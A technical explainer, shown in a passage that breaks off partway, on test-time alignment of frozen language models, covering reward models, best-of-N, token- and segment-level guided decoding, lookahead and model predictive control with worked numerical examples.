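# Aligning language model outputs at test time by planning ahead and revising

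## What test-time alignment is and what it needs

Test-time alignment is a family of methods that bring a language model's outputs closer to stated preferences while the model is answering, without changing the model. A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on very large collections of text. Alignment here means getting the output to match what people want, such as a translation with no sentences missing or advice that helps without doing harm. This is usually done by further training, which changes the weights. Test-time alignment instead spends extra computation on each answer. A procedure outside the model has it write several drafts or continuations, scores them, and uses the scores to pick one or to get a better one.

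A model in this position is called a *frozen model*, which means only that the procedure doesn't change its weights. It may well have had plenty of alignment training already. For example, *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs its method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

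### How a language model writes

Text goes into and out of a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Xia and Deng (2025), in *SDA*, set out the steps behind each one. The network encodes all the text so far, the prompt included, into an internal representation. From this it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities,

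$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

and a sampling routine draws one token according to them. The program appends that token to the text and begins again. $T$ is the temperature. Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. At $T=1$ their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent; at $T=0.5$ the first token's share rises to about 87 per cent. A low temperature makes the output more predictable, and a high one makes it more varied.

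The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt gives different responses on different runs, and test-time alignment depends on those differences. The loop has no step that assesses the response as a whole, and it never revises a token after drawing it, so later tokens have to fit with earlier ones.

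A language model trained only to predict the next token continues text well but answers questions poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no further training, produced the right name and then went on to John McCain, an executive order, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models produced the correct name, but the base model had not learned what people want an answer to look like, and developers need a source for that information.

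### Preference pairs and reward models

They mostly get it from comparisons. Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, so annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Each judgement is recorded as a preference pair: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$.

A reward model turns a large set of pairs into a scorer for text that nobody has compared. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and a response. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which

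$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator picks either one is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the chosen response, over all the pairs. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2, so pairs in the wrong order account for most of the change to the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

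Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter. Adding 10 to all of them leaves the predictions unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. This doesn't affect procedures that compare answers to one prompt, but it is a problem for those that stop at a fixed score, because a threshold that suits one prompt may be far too low for the next.

The reward model's scores also depend on the quality of the preference pairs it was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn crude preferences about format and refusals but nothing about subtle truthfulness. The model also has to extrapolate when it scores text unlike the labelled examples. A procedure that generates many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one will sometimes select such text. This is one way overoptimisation happens, where the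 score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

### Putting preferences into the weights

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the classic way to use a reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 set the pattern, which Lambert describes in three stages. Developers first train a base model on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers. They then train a reward model on comparisons (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts). Finally the language model writes responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point. With $\pi$ for the model under training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model it started as, the aim is to maximise

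$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two distributions over responses have drifted apart and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pursues the same aim without a separate reward model. It takes the preference pairs and adjusts the weights so that the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. The derivation behind it gives the exact solution of the RLHF problem:

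$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z(x)$ there only to make the probabilities add up to one. In words, the ideal aligned model is the starting model with its responses reweighted by their rewards. At $\beta=1$, a response that scores 2 points more than another gains on it by a factor of about 7.4.

RLHF and DPO approximate this reweighting by training, which changes the model's weights and so affects every later user. The formula doesn't require training, so someone with samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a reward model can instead favour the high-scoring samples directly, one prompt at a time.

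### Leaving the weights alone

Test-time alignment is attractive because it allows preferences to change from one request to the next. Wang and colleagues object that RLHF and DPO need another expensive training run whenever the preferences or the task change. With test-time alignment, the same fixed model can serve one user who asks for brevity and another who asks for caution. Xia and Deng do this with a written alignment instruction that accompanies the query.

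Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, add that fine-tuning can overwrite things a model learned earlier, and that outsiders cannot fine-tune a model whose owner keeps the weights private. They concede that fine-tuning has become much cheaper with adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, but it still requires data and access to the model. Test-time methods that intervene in the choice of each token often need access to the model's internals too, which a closed service may not grant, so they are much less appealing there. Methods that work on finished text do not need this access. The drawback of all test-time methods is that they require extra computation for every answer, whereas a training run is done once.

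More fundamentally, selection is limited to responses the model can already produce. In the formula above, a response with zero probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Very small probabilities are nearly as bad. A hundred samples have a 63 per cent chance of including a good answer if good answers turn up once in 100 samples on average, but only a 0.01 per cent chance if they turn up once in a million.

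Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, make this precise. They measure coverage, meaning how much probability the frozen model gives to the responses that an ideal policy $\pi^*$ would return, by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A large $C$ means poor coverage. If the ideal is one particular answer with probability 1/100, then $C=100$. They prove that for any procedure that samples responses and scores them, there are cases where the true quality falls short of the ideal by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the frozen model's own samples. If $C=100$, quality is on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the scorer sounds accurate, but the shortfall can still be 0.25. A scorer that is exactly right on 99 per cent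 of samples and wrong by a full point on the one answer that matters has a mean squared error of only 0.01, and more sampling does not correct its error on that answer.

This worst-case result applies to samples from the original prompt. Adding criticism or an earlier draft to the prompt changes the distribution being sampled, and an answer that was rare at first may become common. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, describe their method as a search for a better context with the weights fixed. But a better context only helps if the model can act on it.

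Researchers disagree about how much unused ability a fixed model has. Pan and colleagues rely on earlier work in which three worked examples and one system prompt brought a base model to a level comparable with fine-tuned ones. Lambert agrees that later training draws out much that a base model already contains. For example, the Allen Institute for AI raised the benchmark average of its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48 by changing the later training while leaving most of the original training as it was. But Lambert argues that a few examples change style and raise scores on a narrow set of chat evaluations, often without improving harder capabilities, and that heavy reinforcement learning now does much more than draw out what was already there. If he is right, test-time alignment should work best where a model can write the wanted answer but does so too rarely, as with omissions, tone or disorder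 in a long text, and worst where the skill is missing.

### Writing as a series of decisions

To do better than draw whole responses and hope, a procedure needs some account of what it can choose and when. Wang and colleagues borrow one from reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. Its parts, applied to text, are these:

- The state $s_t$ is the text so far: the prompt plus everything written up to step $t$.
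- The action $a_t$ is the next unit of text. It may be a token, a segment such as a sentence or a paragraph, or something larger.
- The transition is appending. The next state is $s_t$ followed by $a_t$, with probability 1.
- The reward $R(s_t,a_t)$ is a number for a step. The total for a response of $T$ steps is $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t)$, and the task is to find the actions that make this total as large as possible.

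Text generation is unusual because the transition from one state to the next is deterministic. The only randomness is in which action the model samples, so a procedure can return to any earlier state and try another continuation, and the resulting state is exactly predictable. Lambert illustrates ordinary reinforcement learning with a thermostat, which can switch a heater on but has no control over how fast the room warms. Engineers who use model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead and replans after acting, normally have to learn or build a model of how their system responds, but for text that model is already known.

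The reward is the hard part because reward models usually score a complete response, so $R$ is often zero at every step except the last. If a 600-word answer goes wrong in its second sentence, the final score will not show where the error occurred. RLHF avoids this problem by treating the entire response as a single action, but guided decoding cannot, because it alters the choice of the next token or segment during generation.

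Exhaustive search is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. Every practical method therefore generates and scores a small number of *rollouts*, which are candidate continuations or complete responses, and relies on the frozen model to make most of them sensible.

### Four parts, and best-of-N

Any test-time alignment procedure needs a proposer to generate candidates, a scorer to judge them, a rule for using the scores and a rule for stopping. Best-of-N is the simplest example. Huang and colleagues describe it as drawing $N$ responses independently from the frozen model, getting a reward for each, and returning the response with the highest reward.

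Take an invented prompt: "My train leaves at 9:40 and the station is a 25-minute walk. When should I leave?" With $N=3$, the model and an imaginary reward model might give this:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| A. Leave at 9:15. | 0.4 |
| B. Leave by about 9:05. That gets you there at 9:30, with ten minutes to find your platform. | 2.1 |
| C. Trains are a comfortable way to travel. Plan ahead so that you do not miss yours. | −1.7 |

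The frozen model is the proposer, and the reward model is the scorer. The procedure stops after three candidates and returns B, which has the highest score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores predict that an annotator would pick B over A about 85 per cent of the time and B over C about 98 per cent of the time.

Swapping the scorer changes the outcome without any training. A scorer that rewarded brevity above everything else would return A from the same three answers, and the traveller would miss the train. Best-of-N also never fixes the answers it is given, so if all three had been like C, it would have returned the least bad one.

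Other methods have the same parts but implement them differently. Li and colleagues also sample several responses and score them with a reward model, but they then have the frozen model critique the difference between the best and worst responses and use that critique to generate new ones. They stop after a maximum number of rounds and return the highest-scoring response from any round. Xia and Deng sample one response and have a stronger model, GPT-4.1, rate it from 0 to 100. The lower the rating, the more strongly the alignment instruction shifts the probability of each token in a second attempt. The procedure ends after that attempt.

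### What still needs training

The main model's weights stay fixed in test-time alignment, but other components can still require a good deal of training. Neither Xia and Deng nor Li and colleagues train anything themselves, but Li and colleagues use an existing reward model, and someone had to collect preference pairs and train it.

In other methods, the main work is training the auxiliary model. *LLMdoctor* (2026) trains a small "doctor" model on token-level preference signals to steer a large frozen "patient" model as it writes. Wang and colleagues describe RE-Control, which trains a value function to predict future reward from the frozen model's internal states. Aligner-7B, the rival system in Xia and Deng's experiments, is a separate model trained on 50,000 examples to rewrite another model's answers. Methods labelled "training-free" can still involve training. Pan and colleagues, for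 example, include in their survey a technique that learns a correction from small models and applies it to a large one.

This difference determines how easily a method can adapt to new preferences. A method that trains nothing can adopt a new preference as soon as someone writes it down or supplies another scorer. A method with a trained doctor or value function needs new data and another training run to handle a preference outside its training data. That takes less compute than retraining the large model, but users can no longer get the new preference just by asking for it in a single request.

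## Choosing the unit of text to steer

A procedure that steers a frozen model can intervene at every token, after each segment, or only after the whole response is finished. Smaller units let the procedure correct a bad answer sooner, but they give the scorer less text to evaluate.

### Steering each token

Token-level guided decoding adds a weighted reward to the log-probability of each candidate. For a prompt $x$, the text so far $y_{<t}$ and a candidate token $v$,

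$$\text{score}(v) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\, r(x, y_{<t}, v).$$

The log-probability favours fluent text, and the weight $w$ sets how much the reward counts. Suppose someone has asked how to wash a wool jumper, and the answer so far is "Wash it by hand in". With invented numbers and $w=1$, one step looks like this:

| Candidate | Probability | Log-probability | Reward | Score |
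|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.5 | −1.19 |
| cold | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.8 | −0.40 |
| bleach | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.5 | −3.11 |

Without guidance, the most probable token is "hot", which would shrink the jumper. With guidance, "cold" scores highest, so the program appends it and repeats the calculation for the next token. At $w=0.25$ the reward is too weak to change the outcome, and "hot" still scores higher than "cold" (−0.82 against −1.00). A program can also sample from the softmax of the scores instead of taking the highest. At $w=1$ the probabilities are 30 per cent for "hot", 66 per cent for "cold" and 4 per cent for "bleach".

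*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applied this rule with an ordinary RLHF reward model. At each step, ARGS takes the $k$ most probable tokens, appends each to the text so far, and scores each result with the reward model. The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with $k=10$, $w=1.5$ and a limit of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with human preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Average reward was 19.56 per cent higher than with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

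The same reward model both steered and scored the text, so that gain is weak evidence of better answers. Khanov and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare responses to 300 prompts. ARGS won or tied 64 per cent of comparisons with greedy decoding, but only 54 per cent of those with random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens.

The weight $w$ also needs tuning. Reward rose with $w$ up to a point and then fell, and large weights made the text less coherent. A good setting for one task doesn't carry over to another. For example, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) runs ARGS with $w=1$ on HH-RLHF but $w=0.5$ on four other benchmarks.

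### Why scores for unfinished text are unreliable

A more basic problem is that ARGS uses a reward model trained on complete responses to score fragments such as "Wash it by hand in cold" as if they were whole answers. Bradley–Terry training compares finished responses, so it doesn't determine what a fragment should score. The low score for "bleach" may also be a mistake, since the sentence could have continued "bleach-free detergent".

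What token-level steering needs is a forecast of how the finished response will score. The reweighting formula for the ideal aligned model implies an exact rule for the next token,

$$\pi^*(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big],$$

where the average runs over all the complete responses $y$ that the frozen model might write after $v$. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, point out that nobody can compute this average over all futures, so every token-level method replaces it with an approximation. ARGS replaces it with the reward of the fragment.

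Chittepu and colleagues compared several of these approximations with best-of-N on 1,024 prompts, using the same rewards. Best-of-N performed best among the test-time methods. When separate reward and cost models judged the answers, all the token-level methods were less helpful but more harmless than the unsteered model. ARGS and PARGS were among the poor performers. PARGS trains a reward model on prefixes but gives each prefix the preference label of its full response, which is often wrong because a rejected answer can begin well. CD-Q, which trains a value function to predict the final reward from a prefix, was the strongest token-level method.

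### Scorers built for partial text

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, respond to the problem by changing the form of the reward model. Their autoregressive reward model is itself a language model, with its own next-token probabilities $\pi_r$, and the reward of a response is the sum of its token log-probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Training uses the usual preference pairs and the usual loss. Because the total consists of token scores, the model has one ready for any candidate. GenARM samples from

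$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\pi_r$ gave "hot", "cold" and "bleach" probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, then at $\beta=1$ the combined probabilities would be 0.30, 0.64 and 0.06. Each step takes one pass through each model, however many candidates there are.

Xu and colleagues prove that forcing a reward into this form doesn't limit what it can express. Subtracting $\log\sum_z \exp r(x,z)$ from any reward function turns it into the logarithm of a probability distribution. The subtracted amount is the same for every response to a given prompt, so comparisons between those responses don't change. However, the proof concerns distributions over complete responses. GenARM normalizes the probabilities at every token, which in general gives a different distribution, so the guarantee doesn't extend exactly to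 the text it samples.

In a test that followed the ARGS set-up, with GPT-4 as judge, GenARM won 65 per cent of comparisons with ARGS and lost 26. Against the same base model after DPO training, it won 48 per cent and lost 45. Xu and colleagues found that GenARM beat best-of-16 on general instructions at every model size they tried. Chittepu and colleagues found that best-of-N does best, but they did not test GenARM, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The poor results for ARGS are evidence against scoring fragments with the wrong model, but they don't settle whether token-level steering can work.

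RE-Control, by Kong and colleagues, applies its value function inside the network, to the hidden state $z_t$ from which the final layer computes the logits. As *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) sets out, RE-Control adds a correction $u_t$ to that state:

$$y_t \sim \text{softmax}\big(W(z_t + u_t) + b\big).$$

$W$ and $b$ are the frozen weights of the final layer. To find $u_t$, the program calculates which small change to the hidden state would most increase the predicted final reward, makes that change, and repeats. Changing the hidden state shifts the probabilities of all tokens at once, so the program doesn't have to score a list of candidates.

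The value function is trained to evaluate partial text, using hidden states taken partway through responses and the rewards the completed responses received. Collecting this data takes considerable resources; Kong and colleagues used 349,000 prompts. Hidden states differ between models, so each new frozen model also needs a new value function. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps RE-Control's small three-layer network but also trains it on preference pairs, so it learns from comparisons as well as reward scores.

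### What changed in 2026

*LLMdoctor* objects that a preference pair carries one judgement about a whole response, which GenARM's training has to spread over all the tokens. Words such as "and" and "the" can get high rewards simply because they help the preferred response's total reward exceed the other's.

LLMdoctor instead derives its token rewards by prompting the frozen "patient" model in two ways, once to be helpful and accurate and once to be unhelpful and leave out critical information. For each token in a labelled response, it measures the gap between the log-probabilities under the two prompts. Tokens with a large gap get a positive reward if annotators preferred the response and a negative one if they rejected it, while the rest get no reward. The small "doctor" model trains on these rewards, with the extra condition that its probabilities be consistent over every stretch of a response.

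With GPT-4o as judge and ties counted as half, LLMdoctor scored 62 per cent against GenARM and 61 per cent against DPO. Keeping rewards for the small-gap tokens lowered the score against DPO to 57 per cent, which supports the objection about filler words. Removing the consistency condition lowered it further, to 53 per cent, so a large part of the gain comes from the doctor model's training. At run time LLMdoctor multiplies the two models' probabilities much as GenARM does. It still takes the sign of each reward from the label on the whole response, so a correct and important word in a rejected answer gets a negative reward.

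*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where users want different things. GenARM can combine several preferences by multiplying in a separate reward model for each, with adjustable exponents, but every one of those models has to be trained and run. UniARM trains one autoregressive reward model that takes the desired weights, such as 70 per cent helpfulness and 30 per cent harmlessness, as an input, so a user can change the balance between the trained preferences on each request. The weights rescale and shift internal features that all the preferences share. On a safety task, UniARM improved hypervolume, a measure of how good a range of trade-offs a method can reach, by 18.5 per cent over the previous best single-model method. When a small UniARM steered a larger frozen model, the gain was 9.1 per cent.

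### Steering by segment

Another response to unreliable partial scores is to give an ordinary reward model more text before asking for a score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, do this with rejection sampling, which means drawing candidates until one passes a test. Their method, CARDS, works as follows:

1. The frozen model writes until its next token becomes hard to predict. CARDS measures this by entropy, $-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$, which is about 1.03 for the three candidates in the jumper example and about 0.1 when one token has 98 per cent of the probability and another has the rest. Entropy tends to jump where a new idea begins, so CARDS ends the segment there, or at a length limit such as 32 tokens.
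2. The reward model scores the whole text so far, new segment included.
3. CARDS accepts the segment if the score $r$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise it accepts with probability $\exp((r-\tau)/\beta)$. At $\beta=1$, a segment one point short gets through 37 per cent of the time, and a segment three points short 5 per cent.
4. After a rejection the frozen model writes another segment from the same place. After an acceptance it moves on, and the threshold rises.

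The threshold rises because longer prefixes tend to score higher, so a procedure should compare only candidates of similar length. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, CARDS scored 42 per cent against the DPO model and ARGS scored 27 per cent, with ties counted as half a win. Both methods use reward models trained on complete responses, so this is fairly good evidence that such models do better with segments than with single tokens. GenARM still beat CARDS, with 57 per cent.

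CARDS builds a single response and cannot undo a segment it has accepted, whereas tree search explores several candidates at once. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts with several partial responses, drops the low-scoring ones, and has the frozen model write several continuations of each remaining one, repeating this layer by layer until the responses are complete. In the paper's example, the prompt is a question about whether unicorns were easily caught in medieval times. The search drops affirmative openings and extends those that describe unicorns as mythical.

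TreeBoN scores partial text with a DPO-trained model. It uses the ratio of a token's probability under that model to its probability under the model before DPO training as a token-level reward, and takes a weighted sum of these rewards over the segment. With the same amount of computation, it won 65 per cent of comparisons with best-of-N on TutorEval, a benchmark of tutoring questions, and around 60 per cent on other datasets. RAIN also searches a tree of segments but has the frozen model evaluate its own partial text, so it needs no reward model. Li, Wang and colleagues accept that this is efficient but argue that it does not address inaccurate judgements of incomplete text.

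### How long a segment should be

Scoring short segments catches faults early and wastes little computation when a segment is rejected. Longer segments give the reward model more evidence, but the frozen model has to write more text before a fault can be detected. Researchers disagree about how much text a reward model needs.

Li, Wang and colleagues report that the scores of segments cut by entropy correlate strongly with the scores of the full responses. In their tests, an ordinary reward model was more accurate on such segments than either RAIN's self-evaluation or TreeBoN's weighted DPO reward. However, Qiu and colleagues found that in responses of more than 128 tokens, the reward model's score for the first third had little correlation with its score for the full response, even when the cut fell at the end of a complete thought.

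The two findings are compatible if a scorer's reliability depends on how much of the response is still to come. Some of the CARDS evidence compares a full response with the same response minus its last segment, and almost any scorer would give those two similar scores. When only the first third of a long answer is written, the rest can change its quality far more. Cutting at a natural boundary probably helps, but it can't make up for the missing two-thirds. For long text, a scorer needs to be trained on prefixes or given some of the text that follows.

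### The two "curses"

Wang and colleagues argue that token-level steering suffers from a *curse of horizon*. A 600-token answer takes 600 choices, and the steering method has only one final score to divide among them. Small chances of error also add up. If a steering rule had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making an irreparable mistake at each token, 45 per cent of 600-token answers would contain at least one.

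Rewriting whole responses avoids this but, they argue, runs into a *curse of dimensionality*, because each step is a choice among all possible responses, which are too many to search. They conclude that a procedure should plan in units between the two.

The curse of horizon depends on the scorer more than on the unit. Token-by-token sampling with the exact next-token rule would produce the ideal distribution at any length, but learned scorers fall short of that rule. Xu and colleagues saw ARGS produce gibberish as responses grew longer, and *LLMdoctor* reports that GenARM's guidance starts weak and strengthens as the text proceeds. Still, a 600-token response involves fewer than 600 real decisions, because the preceding text often nearly determines the next token. After "Wash it by hand in cold", for example, nearly all the probability is on "water". Khanov and colleagues found little difference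 between considering 10 candidates and 40, which suggests that few tokens are plausible at any step.

The same concentration of probability weakens the curse of dimensionality. Of the $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, a frozen model with the equivalent of two equally likely options per token would spread its probability over only about $10^{30}$. Even the smaller number is not the cost of the search, which depends on how often good responses turn up. In rejection sampling over whole responses, the expected number of draws is

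$$\frac{\max_y \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)]},$$

and neither the vocabulary nor the length appears in it. Wang and colleagues themselves describe a frozen model as a good source of candidates.

Length matters when many things have to go right in the same response. Suppose a text has independent parts and the frozen model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. With 10 parts, about one response in 9 is entirely right, and with 30 parts, about one in 800. A procedure that checks each part as it goes needs only 1.25 attempts per part on average, or about 38 attempts for the 30-part response, provided that its scorer can identify a good part. The curse of dimensionality therefore does affect long and demanding text, but it grows with the number of separate requirements and is much less severe than the number of possible texts suggests. It is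 also milder for iterative refinement than for independent draws, because a model revising a draft can keep the parts that were right.

### Which unit for which task

The best unit is usually the smallest one that the available scorer can score reliably, as long as it won't need to be revised once later text is written.

Dialogue answers are often short enough to steer as whole responses. Best-of-N works with closed services, and it scores complete responses, which are what ordinary reward models are trained on. Token-level steering makes more sense when users want to adjust a trade-off, such as caution against helpfulness, and a suitable autoregressive reward model already exists.

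Sentences are natural units for translation, because a scorer can compare each one with its source and detect an omission without the rest of the document. Choosing sentence by sentence works less well for pronouns and terminology, which have to agree across the document, so the scorer's input should include the neighbouring sentences.

In *code*, half a function usually can't run, and a line that looks wrong may make sense ten lines later. Running tests on a complete program gives the most trustworthy feedback, so the unit to score is the whole program or a function with its own tests. Wang and colleagues note that code has no natural boundaries for planning and treat fixing one failed test as a step.

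For *long prose*, a paragraph or a few sentences is a reasonable unit for catching errors and omissions early, and keeping several candidates reduces the risk of committing to a poor opening. The whole text also needs checking, because repetition and contradiction between distant paragraphs are visible only there. There is little evidence on long prose, since the head-to-head tests of ARGS, CARDS and GenARM stopped at 128 tokens and TreeBoN's AlpacaFarm tests stopped at 384, or about 300 words.

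## Looking ahead before committing to text

Lookahead makes unfinished text easier to score by adding some of what might follow. The frozen model continues the text from several candidate next steps. The procedure scores these longer results, keeps one step, and discards the other candidates and all the continuations.

Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains*, use an example with two states to show why the most probable next step can be a bad choice. Suppose a sequence in state 1 stays there with probability 0.55 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.45, and that it always returns from state 2. A program that always takes the most probable step never leaves state 1, and ten such steps have a probability of $0.55^{10}$, or 0.25 per cent. Alternating between the states for ten steps has a probability of $0.45^5$, or 1.8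 per cent, about seven times higher.

With lookahead, the program tries each possible next state, follows the most probable steps from there to the end, and multiplies the probabilities along the way. The program moves to state 2 because doing so scores 0.38 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent for staying.

One step of lookahead isn't always enough. Suppose state 2 leads back to state 1 with probability 0.55 and to state 3, where the sequence stays permanently, with probability 0.45. The best route goes straight to state 3 and has a probability of 0.20. A program that tries every pair of next steps finds this route, but one that varies only the next step misses it because the most probable continuation from state 2 leads back to state 1. Li and Bertsekas report that longer lookahead almost always helps in practice, although people have constructed cases where it doesn't.

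### Model predictive control

Control engineers deal with the same difficulty when they steer machinery whose present settings have delayed effects. Model predictive control, or MPC, is a cycle of four steps:

1. Predict what several sequences of actions would lead to over the next $H$ steps. $H$ is the horizon.
2. Choose the sequence with the best predicted result.
3. Carry out only the beginning of it.
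4. Plan again from the new state, with the horizon moved forward.

In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the choice in step 2 is

$$(a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1})^{\text{MPC}} = \arg\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1} R(s_i,a_i).$$

The procedure considers only the immediate reward when $H=1$ and becomes exhaustive search when $H$ equals the length of the whole response. MPC uses a value of $H$ between these two and solves a series of small problems.

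Engineers replan because conditions such as the wind change and because their model of the machine is slightly wrong. Neither problem arises in text generation, but replanning still helps because each time the planning horizon moves forward, the procedure can consider consequences that were previously beyond it.

*LLMPC* (Maher, 2025) tested a language model as a planner. The task was to push a weight on a spring to a target position and bring it to rest there. GPT-4o-mini proposed plans three steps long, a simulation computed the result of each, and a cost function was used to pick the best. The controller carried out two steps of that plan before replanning. Across a range of starting states, the cost was on average 8.21 times the exact optimum with one proposed plan, 2.89 times with five, and 1.30 times with fifteen. GPT-4o-mini was a poor planner, but its plans varied enough for an accurate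 scorer to find a good one. Methods that steer prose have much less accurate scorers.

Maher also reports that success on trip planning rose from 14.5 to 44.6 per cent over seven rounds. In that test the program gave the model a list of the constraints its last plan had broken and prompted it for a new plan, so the gain is stronger evidence for revision than for lookahead. The baseline also had only one attempt.

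### Weighting the plans

If a controller always follows the single best plan, one lucky score can decide what it does. Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, instead averages the actions from all $K$ rollouts and gives more weight to those with higher total reward $\mathcal{J}$:

$$a_t = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(\mathcal{J}_k/\tau)\, a_t^{(k)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(\mathcal{J}_k/\tau)}.$$

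Here $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose three plans begin with pushes of 2, 3 and 6 newtons and have returns of 1.0, 1.5 and 0.2. At $\tau=0.5$ their weights are about 26, 69 and 5 per cent, and the controller pushes with 2.9 newtons. A lower temperature brings the push closer to the best plan's 3 newtons, and a higher one brings it closer to the unweighted average.

Sentences can't be averaged the way forces can, but a text procedure can still use the weights as the probabilities of choosing each candidate. Wang and colleagues adapt MPPI differently, in a planner that keeps good segments from several rollouts.

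### Predictive-Decoding

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, applied MPC to language models in October 2024. Their method, Predictive-Decoding, works like this:

1. The frozen model writes $K$ rollouts from the text so far. Each contains a candidate next step, such as one line of a solution, and $T_0$ further steps of foresight.
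2. The program gives each rollout a value $\mathcal{J}_k$. By default this is the probability that the frozen model assigns to the whole rollout, but a reward model can supply it instead.
3. The program computes $\exp(\mathcal{J}_k/\tau)$ for each rollout and divides by the total.
4. It draws one rollout with those probabilities, appends the first step of that rollout to the text, and discards the rest.
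5. It starts again from the new text and continues until the answer is complete.

The distribution that the method aims for is

$$p(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\,\exp\!\big(\bar{\mathcal{J}}(a)/\tau\big),$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{J}}(a)$ is the mean value of the rollouts that begin with $a$.

Take an invented case. Someone wants a plan for a day in a town whose museum closes at noon. The frozen model gives a probability of 0.7 to opening with a long breakfast by the river and 0.3 to opening with the museum. Both are perfectly good first sentences. But after a long breakfast most rollouts send the visitor to a closed museum, and their mean return is 0.2. The rollouts that begin at the museum average 0.9. With $\tau=0.5$:

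| Opening | Model probability | Mean future return | $\exp(\bar{\mathcal{J}}/\tau)$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.04 | 0.37 |
| Museum | 0.3 | 0.9 | 6.05 | 1.81 | 0.63 |

The museum opening rises from 30 to 63 per cent. At $\tau=2$ it would reach only 38 per cent, and at $\tau=0.1$ it would be almost certain.

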